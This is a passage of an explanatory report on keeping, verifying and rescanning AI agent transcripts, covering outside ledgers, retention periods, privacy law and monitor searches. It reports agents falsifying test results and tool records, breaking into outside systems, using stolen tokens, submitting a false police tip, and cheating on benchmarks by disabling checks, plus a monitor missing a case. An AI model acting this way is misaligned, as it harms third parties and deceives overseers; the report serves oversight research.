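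Dai and colleagues built and tested an outside recorder. It keeps a ledger of everything that passes between the scaffolding and the model, and of every process that starts and every file that changes on the agent's machine. Separate database accounts keep the scaffolding from writing to the ledger, and in the strictest tests the agent's only route to the network ran through the recorder. A program then compares the ledger with the agent's own record. Anything in the ledger that is missing from the agent's record is an omission, and anything that appears only in the agent's record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

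This comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash check. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before running three agents with a model they hadn't used before. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these alarms came from one harmless condition, which the researchers then added to the exemptions.

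Another experiment showed that the ledger needs to cover the agent's machine as well as the model. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues used software that changed failing test results into passing ones before they reached the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the same false results. But the ledger of the machine had each test's exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

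That experiment resembles what happened at OpenAI, except that the agents at OpenAI falsified the results themselves. An exit code also records little. It can show that a test failed, but not that somebody changed a name in a file the agent read.

Few companies are likely to have anything like this ledger. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, and 1.08 times would have been enough, so storage isn't the main obstacle.

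### Comparing records that different people keep

A company that controls both the agent's log and the outside ledger could still rewrite both to match. Records that someone else controls make this much harder. Zhao describes an invented case in which a firm's email agent has a signed, hash-chained log that lists three external emails with attachments. The log passes verification, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that the log doesn't account for every email, but investigators would need further records to show who sent the extra one.

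In another version of the case, the firm loses an hour of its permission server's log during a storage migration. Zhao argues that the auditor should report the loss as a failing in its own right, but shouldn't conclude that the agent lacked permission, because evidence of permission might have been in the missing hour. This approach seems fair for an honest accident, but it could reward an operator that loses records on purpose. A deposited hash can prove that a lost entry existed, but the entry can be recovered only from a copy held elsewhere.

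The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how useful separate records can be. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to a break-in to its systems. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Neither company had written the other's records, so these matches were strong evidence that both were investigating the same attack.

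METR used a similar comparison to check whether its transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had posted each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely sender for six more, and could not trace the last. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Tracing messages had also shown that an earlier set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30%. Those files could have passed any hash check even though most of the activity was missing.

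For most kinds of entry, somebody other than the agent is in a position to keep a matching record.

| Entry in the transcript | Record to compare it with | Who might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Command or file change | Process and file log from outside the sandbox | Security team |
| Web request | Log of the network proxy | Network team |
| Email | Delivery log of the mail gateway | IT department |
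| Permission or approval | Log of the server that issues permissions | Identity team |
| Action on another company's system | That company's server log | The other company |
| Reasoning and output | Stored copy of the model call | Model provider |

The plan log is the hardest part to check in this way. A company that rents its model may be able to ask the provider for its copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. But when OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own agents, it is both provider and operator. Hugging Face could use its servers' records to show what OpenAI's agents had done there, but OpenAI held the record of the agents' reasoning.

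If an operator altered an action record, another company's logs might reveal the change years later. Altering a plan log would probably leave no such trace. Depositing hashes early therefore matters more for the plan log than for the action record, even though a hash preserves misleading reasoning as well as it preserves honest reasoning.

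## Deciding how long to keep transcripts

Deleted text can't be recovered from its hash, so anyone who stores transcripts has to choose a retention period, which is how long to keep them before deleting them. Investigators would like to keep everything indefinitely, while the people whose emails and files appear in the transcripts would mostly prefer quick deletion. The 2026 incidents give a rough idea of the downsides each choice would have had.

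### How late the discoveries were

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and had identified the first three Claude incidents by the next day. The exact dates of the Claude runs aren't public, so the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Time until discovery | 30 days' retention | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (8–13 July, linked to OpenAI on 20 July) | 7 to 12 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
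| Earliest of the first three Claude incidents (April, found on 24 July) | 85 to 114 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Claude Opus 4.6 incident (January, found in August) | 182 to 242 days | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |

A six-month retention period would have been too short for the January incident. Even if the incident happened as late as 31 January and Anthropic found it as early as 1 August, the transcript would have been deleted on 31 July.

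The January incident took longer to find partly because Anthropic's first search missed it. That search covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found another set of transcripts from runs with internet access only later, while assembling material for METR. A retention period therefore has to cover the months before anyone thinks to search and the extra time needed if the first search fails.

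It was also partly luck that the delays weren't longer. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, and the timing of that disclosure was unrelated to when the Claude runs took place. If OpenAI had disclosed its incident in late November, keeping transcripts for six months would not have been long enough for the April incident either.

The table's three rows are too few to show how long discovery usually takes, and they are a biased sample because they include only incidents that somebody found. The delay for any undiscovered incident is still growing. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that when attackers compromise an agent in small steps, six months may pass before anyone recognises that the steps are connected. Two years is about three times the longest delay in the table, which is a sensible margin, but nobody has derived that figure from data.

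Old transcripts also help investigators check whether an incident was isolated. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, the search could have covered only the previous month.

### What the storage costs

If those 481 million transcripts average 50,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, the text comes to about 96 terabytes. Storing it would cost about $2,200 a month at $0.023 per gigabyte per month, the long-standing US list price of Amazon's standard cloud storage.

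The average of 50,000 tokens is a guess. The seven runs in the Claude incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and were probably far longer, while many logs of subagents and training exercises are probably shorter. If the average were 500,000 tokens, the text would cost about $22,000 a month.

A working archive contains more than text, so the next table adds the other main items. A company can replace the assumed figures with its own.

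| What the company stores | Assumption | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript text | 50,000 tokens each | 96 TB | $2,200 |
| Search index | As large as the text | 96 TB | $2,200 |
| Full tool outputs and files that the model saw only in part | Twice as large as the text | 192 TB | $4,400 |
| Screenshots | 50 of 200 KB each, in one transcript out of ten | 481 TB | $11,100 |
| Second copy of everything | Same price | 865 TB | $19,900 |
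| Total | | 1,730 TB | $39,800 |

The total is about $480,000 a year, and more than half of it goes on screenshots and their copies. Compression would shrink the text to perhaps a third of its size. Moving the second copy to an archive service at around $0.001 per gigabyte would nearly halve the bill, although such services can take many hours to return a file. Prices may have changed, but even twice this total would be small for a company that trains frontier models.

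Keeping transcripts longer also takes less extra space than one might expect when use is growing. If the number of transcripts doubles every year, keeping the last two years' worth takes only 50% more space than keeping one year's, and keeping all of them forever takes at most twice as much space as keeping one year's.

Most companies that use agents can store their transcripts for a trivial amount of money. A business with 1,000 runs a day, at 100,000 tokens each, produces about 146 gigabytes of text a year and can store it for less than $4 a month. Having a model read an archive costs far more than storing it, but a company pays for that only when it searches the archive. The price of storage is therefore a poor reason to delete transcripts after 30 days, and the good reasons concern what the transcripts contain.

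### Whose secrets are in the archive

An agent that sorts someone's email copies the email into its transcript as tool results, and one that fixes software copies source code, perhaps including a password that a programmer left in a settings file. A thief who broke into the transcript archive would therefore get pieces of every system the agents had used, not just a company's mail, along with reasoning that often explains which pieces matter. Transcripts of cybersecurity tests also contain working methods of attack.

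The transcripts most useful as evidence can also be the most sensitive. For example, if the production data that Opus 4.7 reached appears in its transcripts, keeping them as proof of the intrusion means keeping another copy of that data.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't set a number of days for keeping transcripts. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what a stated purpose needs, and its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Possible future usefulness is a weak purpose. Finding unauthorised actions by the company's agents is a better one, but the company still has to show why it needs a particular transcript for a particular length of time. The delays in the Claude cases would be decent evidence for keeping transcripts of cybersecurity tests for a year or more,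 but much weaker evidence for keeping a conversation in which someone plans a holiday.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Replacing names with codes doesn't end these obligations if somebody can match the codes back to the names. When a business sends its customers' data to a model provider, the business normally decides what the data is for and the provider processes it on the business's behalf. A provider that wants to keep the same text for its own safety research takes on responsibility for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

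Contracts with AI providers often set how long the provider keeps transcripts before any incident occurs. OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 allowed it to keep business customers' API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, mainly to look for abuse. Anthropic's consumer terms that year set a retention period of five years for users who allowed training on their chats and 30 days for those who did not. It could keep content that broke its usage rules for up to two years. These terms change often, so a company should check its current contract. If the limit is 30 days, a customer who takes six weeks to discover that an agent deleted its database will be too late to get the provider's copy of the transcript.

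Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, a service term under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after processing. This removes one large collection of secrets, but it also prevents the provider from searching those runs later, so only the customer can keep a transcript. Even the customer's copy may lack the original reasoning, since some providers return only a summary and an encrypted version that the customer can't read. After an incident, the two might be able to recover the reasoning if the customer has saved the encrypted version and the provider still has the key and agrees to use it. A customer who wants that option should have it written into the contract.

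### A court order to stop deleting

A court order can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete transcripts. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models, and it wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

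The order applied to consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary business use of OpenAI's API, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The publishers later obtained an order for 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld it in January 2026.

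For months, OpenAI therefore kept the deleted chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The order could not recover chats that OpenAI had already deleted, and it had no effect on text that OpenAI had never stored. Anyone who wants to be certain that an archive won't end up in a lawsuit has to avoid creating it.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep logs, though its requirements are weaker than many summaries suggest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the duties as they now stand. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.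 Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other law, especially data protection law, can override them. Under Article 21, authorities can ask providers for access to the logs.

None of these logging duties has started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended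 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The main retention periods are as follows.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must keep | How long | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatically generated logs under their control | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Technical documentation and similar papers, but not logs | Ten years after the system goes on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
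| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed the code | Information gathered on serious incidents | At least five years | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The full text of required publications from which they have removed passages | Five years | January 2026 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention reasoning text. For most high-risk systems, it requires only logs that help to identify risks and monitor how the system is working. (Remote biometric identification systems must log at least certain fields, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result.) A company could probably keep an agent's action record for six months, delete its plan log the same day and argue that it had complied. And none of the agents in the 2026 incidents appears to have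 been doing work that the Act classes as high-risk.

The incident-reporting rules start too late to preserve the transcripts an investigation may need. The EU code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Their reports must eventually include a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs behind them. But signatories report to the best of their knowledge, and their duty to keep records for five years applies to information they have gathered about an incident. The code does not require them to keep ordinary transcripts in case someone later discovers an incident.

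According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that providers should continuously document early signs of an incident because these are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of it. This is a good argument for retention, but it doesn't establish a minimum period for transcripts.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), available in AGORA, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Transcripts would usually be the best evidence of such deception, but the reporting rules don't require developers to keep them.

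New York's counterpart, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CIO Dive, it will require large AI developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. Neither duty explicitly requires developers to store transcripts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's financial regulator may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

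As a result, none of the periods in the table would have required Anthropic to keep the January transcript until August, and it had the transcript because of its own practices.

### The argument for 30 days

A careful company could still choose to delete nearly all transcripts after a month, because deletion is the only protection that doesn't depend on other protections working. Staff can't browse a deleted transcript, an intruder can't copy it, a court can't order its disclosure, and future managers can't decide to train a model on it. Access controls and privacy policies have to work every day of the retention period, and the archive becomes a more attractive target as it grows.

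The benefits of keeping transcripts are also spread very unevenly. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems, or about one in 69 million. If break-ins were about as rare in ordinary customers' transcripts, a company would have to keep tens of millions of transcripts, including people's documents, to preserve evidence of one. The rate among customers could be higher or lower, since nobody has published a comparable search of their data. All four Claude incidents came from tests on separate infrastructure with no access to customers' data. So the best evidence for long retention comes from tests, where retention does the least damage to privacy.

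Late discovery also helps victims less than early discovery. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but by the time someone finds a seven-month-old intrusion, stolen credentials may have expired and backups may be gone. The long delays may also reflect weak monitoring more than the nature of agents. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A firm deadline might even lead to earlier discovery, because a team that knows its transcripts will be deleted in 30 days has a strong reason to check them in the first week.

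These arguments are strong for personal assistants and ordinary chat, but weaker for agents that can break into other people's systems. The victims in those cases had not consented to any risk, and a late warning still lets them look for other damage, change credentials and tell the people affected. Faster checking also doesn't remove the need for a second look. When Anthropic tested its new monitors for stored transcripts on the three incidents from July, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Once a 30-day rule had deleted the transcripts, nobody could recheck them to find a mistake like that.

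### Keeping less, or keeping it more safely

The two sides of this argument mostly concern different transcripts, so one compromise is to set retention periods by risk. This is difficult because someone has to assess the risk before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's first search shows how this could fail. If the company had sorted its tests by whether it believed they could reach the internet, it would have classed the January run as low-risk and deleted its transcripts first. Sorting by what the model can do and what the task requires is safer, because investigators may need to find mistakes about network settings.

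Keeping a random sample is a poor substitute for keeping every transcript. If Anthropic had kept 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 7% chance of keeping at least one of the seven incident runs. A sample can show how often agents do something common, such as ignoring an instruction, but it will usually miss something rare.

Another option is to delete the text and keep a short summary of each run, such as the network addresses the agent contacted. This would cost little and be much less intrusive. However, when Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, it flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and a model had to read those to identify the four incidents. A company that had kept only the addresses would have had no way to tell which of the flagged runs mattered.

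Redaction, which removes particular details and keeps the rest, works well for credentials if the software always replaces a given credential with the same label. If "credential 17" appears both where Mythos 5 stole a credential and where it used it, an investigator can connect the theft to the use without having a working password. Replacing every secret with "removed" would lose that connection. Redacting every name would cause a different problem, because Anthropic had to know which organisations Claude had attacked in order to warn them. A company can replace names with labels too, and keep the list that links labels to real names in a separate, encrypted file with tighter access. Redaction software will also miss some details, especially in free text, where "the only dentist in the village" may identify someone as surely as a name.

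Restricting access helps however long transcripts are kept. For instance, software could search the whole archive while people read only the transcripts it flags, with a second person's approval and a record of every search. This protects against curious employees and makes theft harder, but it doesn't protect against a court order.

An incident should suspend the normal retention period, whatever its length. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to an investigation or a lawsuit. Without one, deletion of the Hugging Face attack transcripts under a 30-day rule would have started on 7 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Deciding how much to hold is harder. Holding only the runs that went wrong gives investigators nothing to compare them with, and Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR access to transcripts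 from outside the period of the incidents. The order against OpenAI was too broad and covered most of a service's users. A sensible hold might name the models, test environments and dates involved, add a sample of similar runs in which nothing happened, and set a date for review.

### Deleting by destroying a key

Deleting a transcript completely is difficult because copies may be in backups, at a second data centre and with outside investigators. A company can get around this by encrypting each transcript, or each entry in it, with its own random key and storing the keys separately. Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy of that transcript or entry unreadable at once. The keys take up little space. At 32 bytes each, one key for every transcript in Anthropic's search would come to about 15 gigabytes.

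This may seem to conflict with a hash chain, which should reveal any deletion. It doesn't, as long as the software calculates the hashes from the encrypted text:

own hash = H(previous hash, entry number, encrypted text, H(key))

Suppose a customer asks the company to erase a medical letter contained in the second of three entries. The company destroys the key to entry 2, so nobody can read the entry, but leaves the encrypted text in place. An auditor who later checks the chain needs the previous hash, the entry number, the encrypted text and the hash of the key, none of which has changed. The auditor therefore gets the same hashes for entries 2 and 3 as before, and the last hash still matches the one that the company deposited outside. The auditor can still confirm that entry 2 existed, where it stood in the chain and roughly how long it was.

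If the software had hashed the readable letter instead, the auditor could not recalculate the hash of entry 2 after the company erased the text. The old hash could also reveal a short entry. Someone who suspected that it said "Diagnosis: diabetes" could hash those words with the same entry number and previous hash, and check for a match. Random encryption prevents this guessing.

The formula includes a hash of the key, recorded at the start, to commit the operator to a single key. Without it, a dishonest operator using some common ciphers could prepare an encrypted text that opens as one message with one key and as another message with a second key, then choose later which to show. The hash reveals nothing useful after the company destroys the key.

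In practice, forgotten copies are the biggest weakness. A readable copy of the letter may remain in a search index, a monitor's report that quotes it, or a file that an analyst downloaded. A backup of the key store would undo the deletion completely. The GDPR's text doesn't specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so a company that relies on this method should be ready to show that no copy of the key survives.

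An operator could also misuse this method to hide something, by destroying the key to an embarrassing plan log and claiming that a customer had asked for the deletion. The chain would prove that an entry had existed but not what it contained. Destroying a key should therefore require two people's approval, be logged with the reason, and be impossible while a legal hold applies. For its most dangerous tests, a company could also give an outside party a sealed copy of the keys to hold until the retention period ends.

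If each entry is encrypted with its own key, a company can combine several of these compromises. After 30 days, it could destroy the keys to tool results that contain customers' documents and keep the agent's reasoning and commands for longer. The reasoning will sometimes repeat what was in the documents, so the company would need to redact it too. A starting schedule might look like this.

| Transcripts | Retention period | Main reason |
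|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities, and research models | At least two years | They produced all four Claude incidents and usually contain no customers' data |
| A company's own agents with access to live systems | Two years, with 30 days to six months for personal documents in tool results | Mistakes can affect outsiders who have no record of their own |
| Customers' agents that can change outside systems | Six months to a year, under terms the customer has agreed to | Serious harm is possible, but so is serious intrusion |
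| Personal assistants and chat | 30 days, or longer for runs that a monitor has flagged | The cost to privacy is high and the evidence for longer retention is weak |

Even this schedule would delete the records of some incidents before anyone looked for them. If a customer's agent did what Claude Opus 4.6 did in January and the company kept transcripts for six months, it would have deleted the record before a search in August. A customer that finds this unacceptable can keep its own copy for longer, which would cost a few dollars a month and make the customer responsible for protecting it.

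## Searching old transcripts with newer monitors

Keeping a transcript for two years is only worthwhile if someone goes back to it. Many transcripts will already have passed a check, either during the run or soon afterwards. But the monitor the company had at the time checked only for what its builders had thought of. Because the transcript doesn't change, a later monitor can check it again.

### What a second look can add

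Suppose that agents do something harmful in 100 runs, and the real-time monitor catches 90 of them. A year later, the company has a monitor that would catch 95 of the same 100. Rescanning the transcripts with the new monitor would find at least five of the ten runs that the old one missed, because the new monitor misses only five in total. It would find all ten if the old monitor had already caught those five. A monitor that catches more of the same runs will therefore always find something new. Even a new monitor that caught only 90 would find at least one of the ten, and possibly all of them, as long as it didn't miss exactly the same runs as the old one.

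Even the same model can do better in a rescan than it did live. A monitor that has to approve each command within a second or two can't read much, and the run's outcome isn't available yet. In a rescan, it can read the whole transcript, including the outcome. If the monitor was built after the run, the agent also can't have tailored its wording to it, although it might have written guardedly in general.

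Searching old transcripts with a new question can help even if monitors haven't improved. The company whose agent deleted the "legal-hold" folder might have had a real-time monitor for malware and stolen data. A much stronger model with the same instructions would probably have missed the deletion too, because its instructions didn't mention protected files. OpenAI similarly says that some failures of its deployed models appear only across the full range of real use, so nobody can list them in advance. One of its methods is to have a reasoning model look for signs of trouble in how users react, even when the users haven't noticed a problem.

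The results of a transcript search can depend heavily on what it looks for. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, a general search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls that a more specific search later found.

If most of the benefit of rescanning old transcripts comes from stronger monitors, a company should rescan its archive whenever a much better model comes out. If most of it comes from asking new questions, the company should rescan when it hears of a new kind of incident, and last year's model may be good enough.

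### Anthropic's searches, from July to October

Anthropic's first search began on 23 July 2026 and had to cover 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have been online. Reading the transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken one person almost 12 years of full-time work. To disclose any incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to search for and which files to open. The search found three incidents across six runs.

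An agentic search is fast, but it is hard to know what it has skipped. Anthropic later explained that this one missed the set of transcripts in which a further scan, in August, found the January incident. The August scan probably didn't need a better monitor to find it. The model had taken administrator control of a stranger's machine, and the first search would have had a good chance of detecting that if it had covered the run.

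Anthropic also ran monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It reported on 31 August that the monitors had found several badly configured sandboxes. Models had made use of the mistakes without compromising anything outside.

For its largest search, Anthropic used a fixed procedure instead of leaving the search to the agent's discretion. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other tests, training environments and logs of subagents. It first checked every transcript for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

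The first stage didn't need a plan log, because the addresses it checked for appear in the action record, either in a command or in its output. The models' written reasoning could matter only in the second stage, when Claude had to decide whether an address meant a break-in or a routine download.

Because of this design, the finding of "nothing as severe" applies only to runs that showed signs of touching the internet. If an agent deleted a protected folder on an internal server, its transcript might contain no public address, and the scan would then have discarded the transcript before any model read it.

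For those runs, it is mildly reassuring that the scan found all four known incidents. A scan that finds only half of such incidents would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. But the four came from tests built by the same outside firm, so they may have been similar enough that a scan that found one would find the rest. The scan's designers also already knew about them.

The review that Anthropic published on 9 October went beyond cybersecurity tests and covered what models had done on live websites. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Anthropic listed four types of unintended behaviour, some of it on federal, state and local government sites, and judged the real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details:

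- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and discovered a flaw there that let it run commands and finish its calculation.
- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs money.
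- Several models used free link-shortening services to get around the length limits on some of Anthropic's web tools.

The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that was doing example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Haiku filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

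Haiku submitted the tip on 18 July, and the Philadelphia police say Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Between those dates, Anthropic completed and published the largest transcript search it has described. Even if that search covered the Haiku run, there was no particular reason for the run to be flagged, because the form was open to the public and the model didn't break into anything. To find the tip, someone had to ask whether Claude had told lies on other people's websites.

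New questions led to the three July incidents and the October cases, and wider coverage led to the January one. None of these discoveries clearly depended on a stronger monitor. They could be called ordinary monitoring done late, since a simple check for public addresses would probably have flagged the January run in January. But Anthropic made no such search until another company's incident prompted it, and it could still search seven months after the run because it had the transcripts.

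### Cheating that old test scores had hidden

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define this as exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how it works in practice. An agent that cheats gets a good score, so reviewers can't detect cheating from the score alone. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and there were too many for people to read.

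| Test | What the agent should do | How some agents cheated | Share of transcripts (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Looked up the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Read a newer version that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in public software | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
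| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Crashed the server by some other means | 4.8% |

These percentages count only successful cheating, and some are based on only a few cases. For SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had 2,490 transcripts, one from each of five models on each of 498 tasks. CAISI reports that OpenAI's o3 looked up newer code in two of them, and that o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that only satisfied the tests. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it was going to download the official fix for "a lesson". Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model guessed at the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses were right.

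In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on the test, examples of what to count and what to ignore, the score, and the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed each instance of successful cheating.

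CAISI reached that design by trial and error. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with overzealous reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search, and then remove the false alarms by hand. Reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. In hacking puzzles, the secret can be hidden in so many places that an honest solution may look like cheating. Anyone planning to rescan an archive should therefore store each task's purpose, rules and result along with the transcript.

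Averaging can also miss rare cases. If one reviewer is almost sure and gives a 9 while the other two give 2s, the average is 4.3 and the case is excluded. Averaging works well for estimating how common cheating is, because it removes one reviewer's odd mistakes. Someone looking for a single serious incident would do better to read every transcript that any reviewer scores highly.

Outsiders can also check old transcripts for newly discovered problems if they have access to the transcripts. The SWE-bench project publishes the transcripts that developers submit with their scores. When users discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in a software project's change history, other people checked the published transcripts to see how much this had affected the rankings.

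METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, and that there were probably more attempts that failed. Even the lowest cheating rate in CAISI's results, 0.1%, is tens of thousands of times the rate of break-ins like Claude's, which occurred in seven of 481 million runs. A search for cheating can therefore succeed in a far smaller archive than a search for such break-ins.

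Software for this work is improving. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes example scanners for it. One uses a text pattern to list commands that failed because the program wasn't installed, which takes almost no compute. Another has a language model read every message and judge whether the agent suspected it was being tested. *Transect* (2026), which builds on Inspect Scout, lets users write their own categories for a family of tests and reuse them, so they may be able to investigate a new question in an afternoon without building a new system.

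### Several monitors on the same transcripts

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three July incidents, and the results give some idea of how much the choice of monitor matters. The table shows the share of the agent's actions or turns that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
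| Auto-mode classifier, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor for stored transcripts, aimed mainly at sabotage | About 1% | About 50% | Caught, probably only because the model described the harm |

The cyber classifiers would be nearly useless for searching an archive of hacking tests, even though they look best in the table. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many actions that came before the model reached the internet. In an archive of 141,006 such runs, they might flag almost every run. The monitor for stored transcripts is far more selective, but it missed the Mythos 5 case, which was the most worrying of the three.

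These monitors differ in their instructions and purpose as well as their underlying models, so the table doesn't measure the gain from a stronger monitor. It is better evidence for running several monitors with different instructions.

Dai and colleagues' test on altered records comes closer, because different models judged the same 115 records. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged far more of the altered records than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but also far more of the genuine ones. The gap between hit rate and false alarm rate was almost the same for both models, at 43 and 44 percentage points, so Gemini wasn't clearly better at telling altered records from genuine ones. A company that replaces its monitor and gets twice as many flags should check whether the new one is better at making this distinction before concluding that it is stronger. A fair comparison would give both monitors the same instructions and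 allow each the same number of false alarms.

The expectation that better monitors will find more in old transcripts therefore rests mostly on logic and on the general improvement of AI models. These are good reasons, but the searches of 2025 and 2026 provide much more evidence for the value of asking new questions about old transcripts than for the value of using better monitors.

### The cost in money and attention

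Anthropic hasn't published what its largest search cost, but the earlier guess of 50,000 tokens per transcript allows a rough estimate. The table assumes a model price of $1 per million tokens read, false flags on 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and ten minutes for a person to check each flag.

| | Model reads all 481 million | Model reads only the 9.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Text to read | 24 trillion tokens | 460 billion tokens |
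| Cost of reading | $24 million | $460,000 |
| False alarms | 481,000 | 9,200 |
| Time for people to check them | 40 working years | 9 working months |

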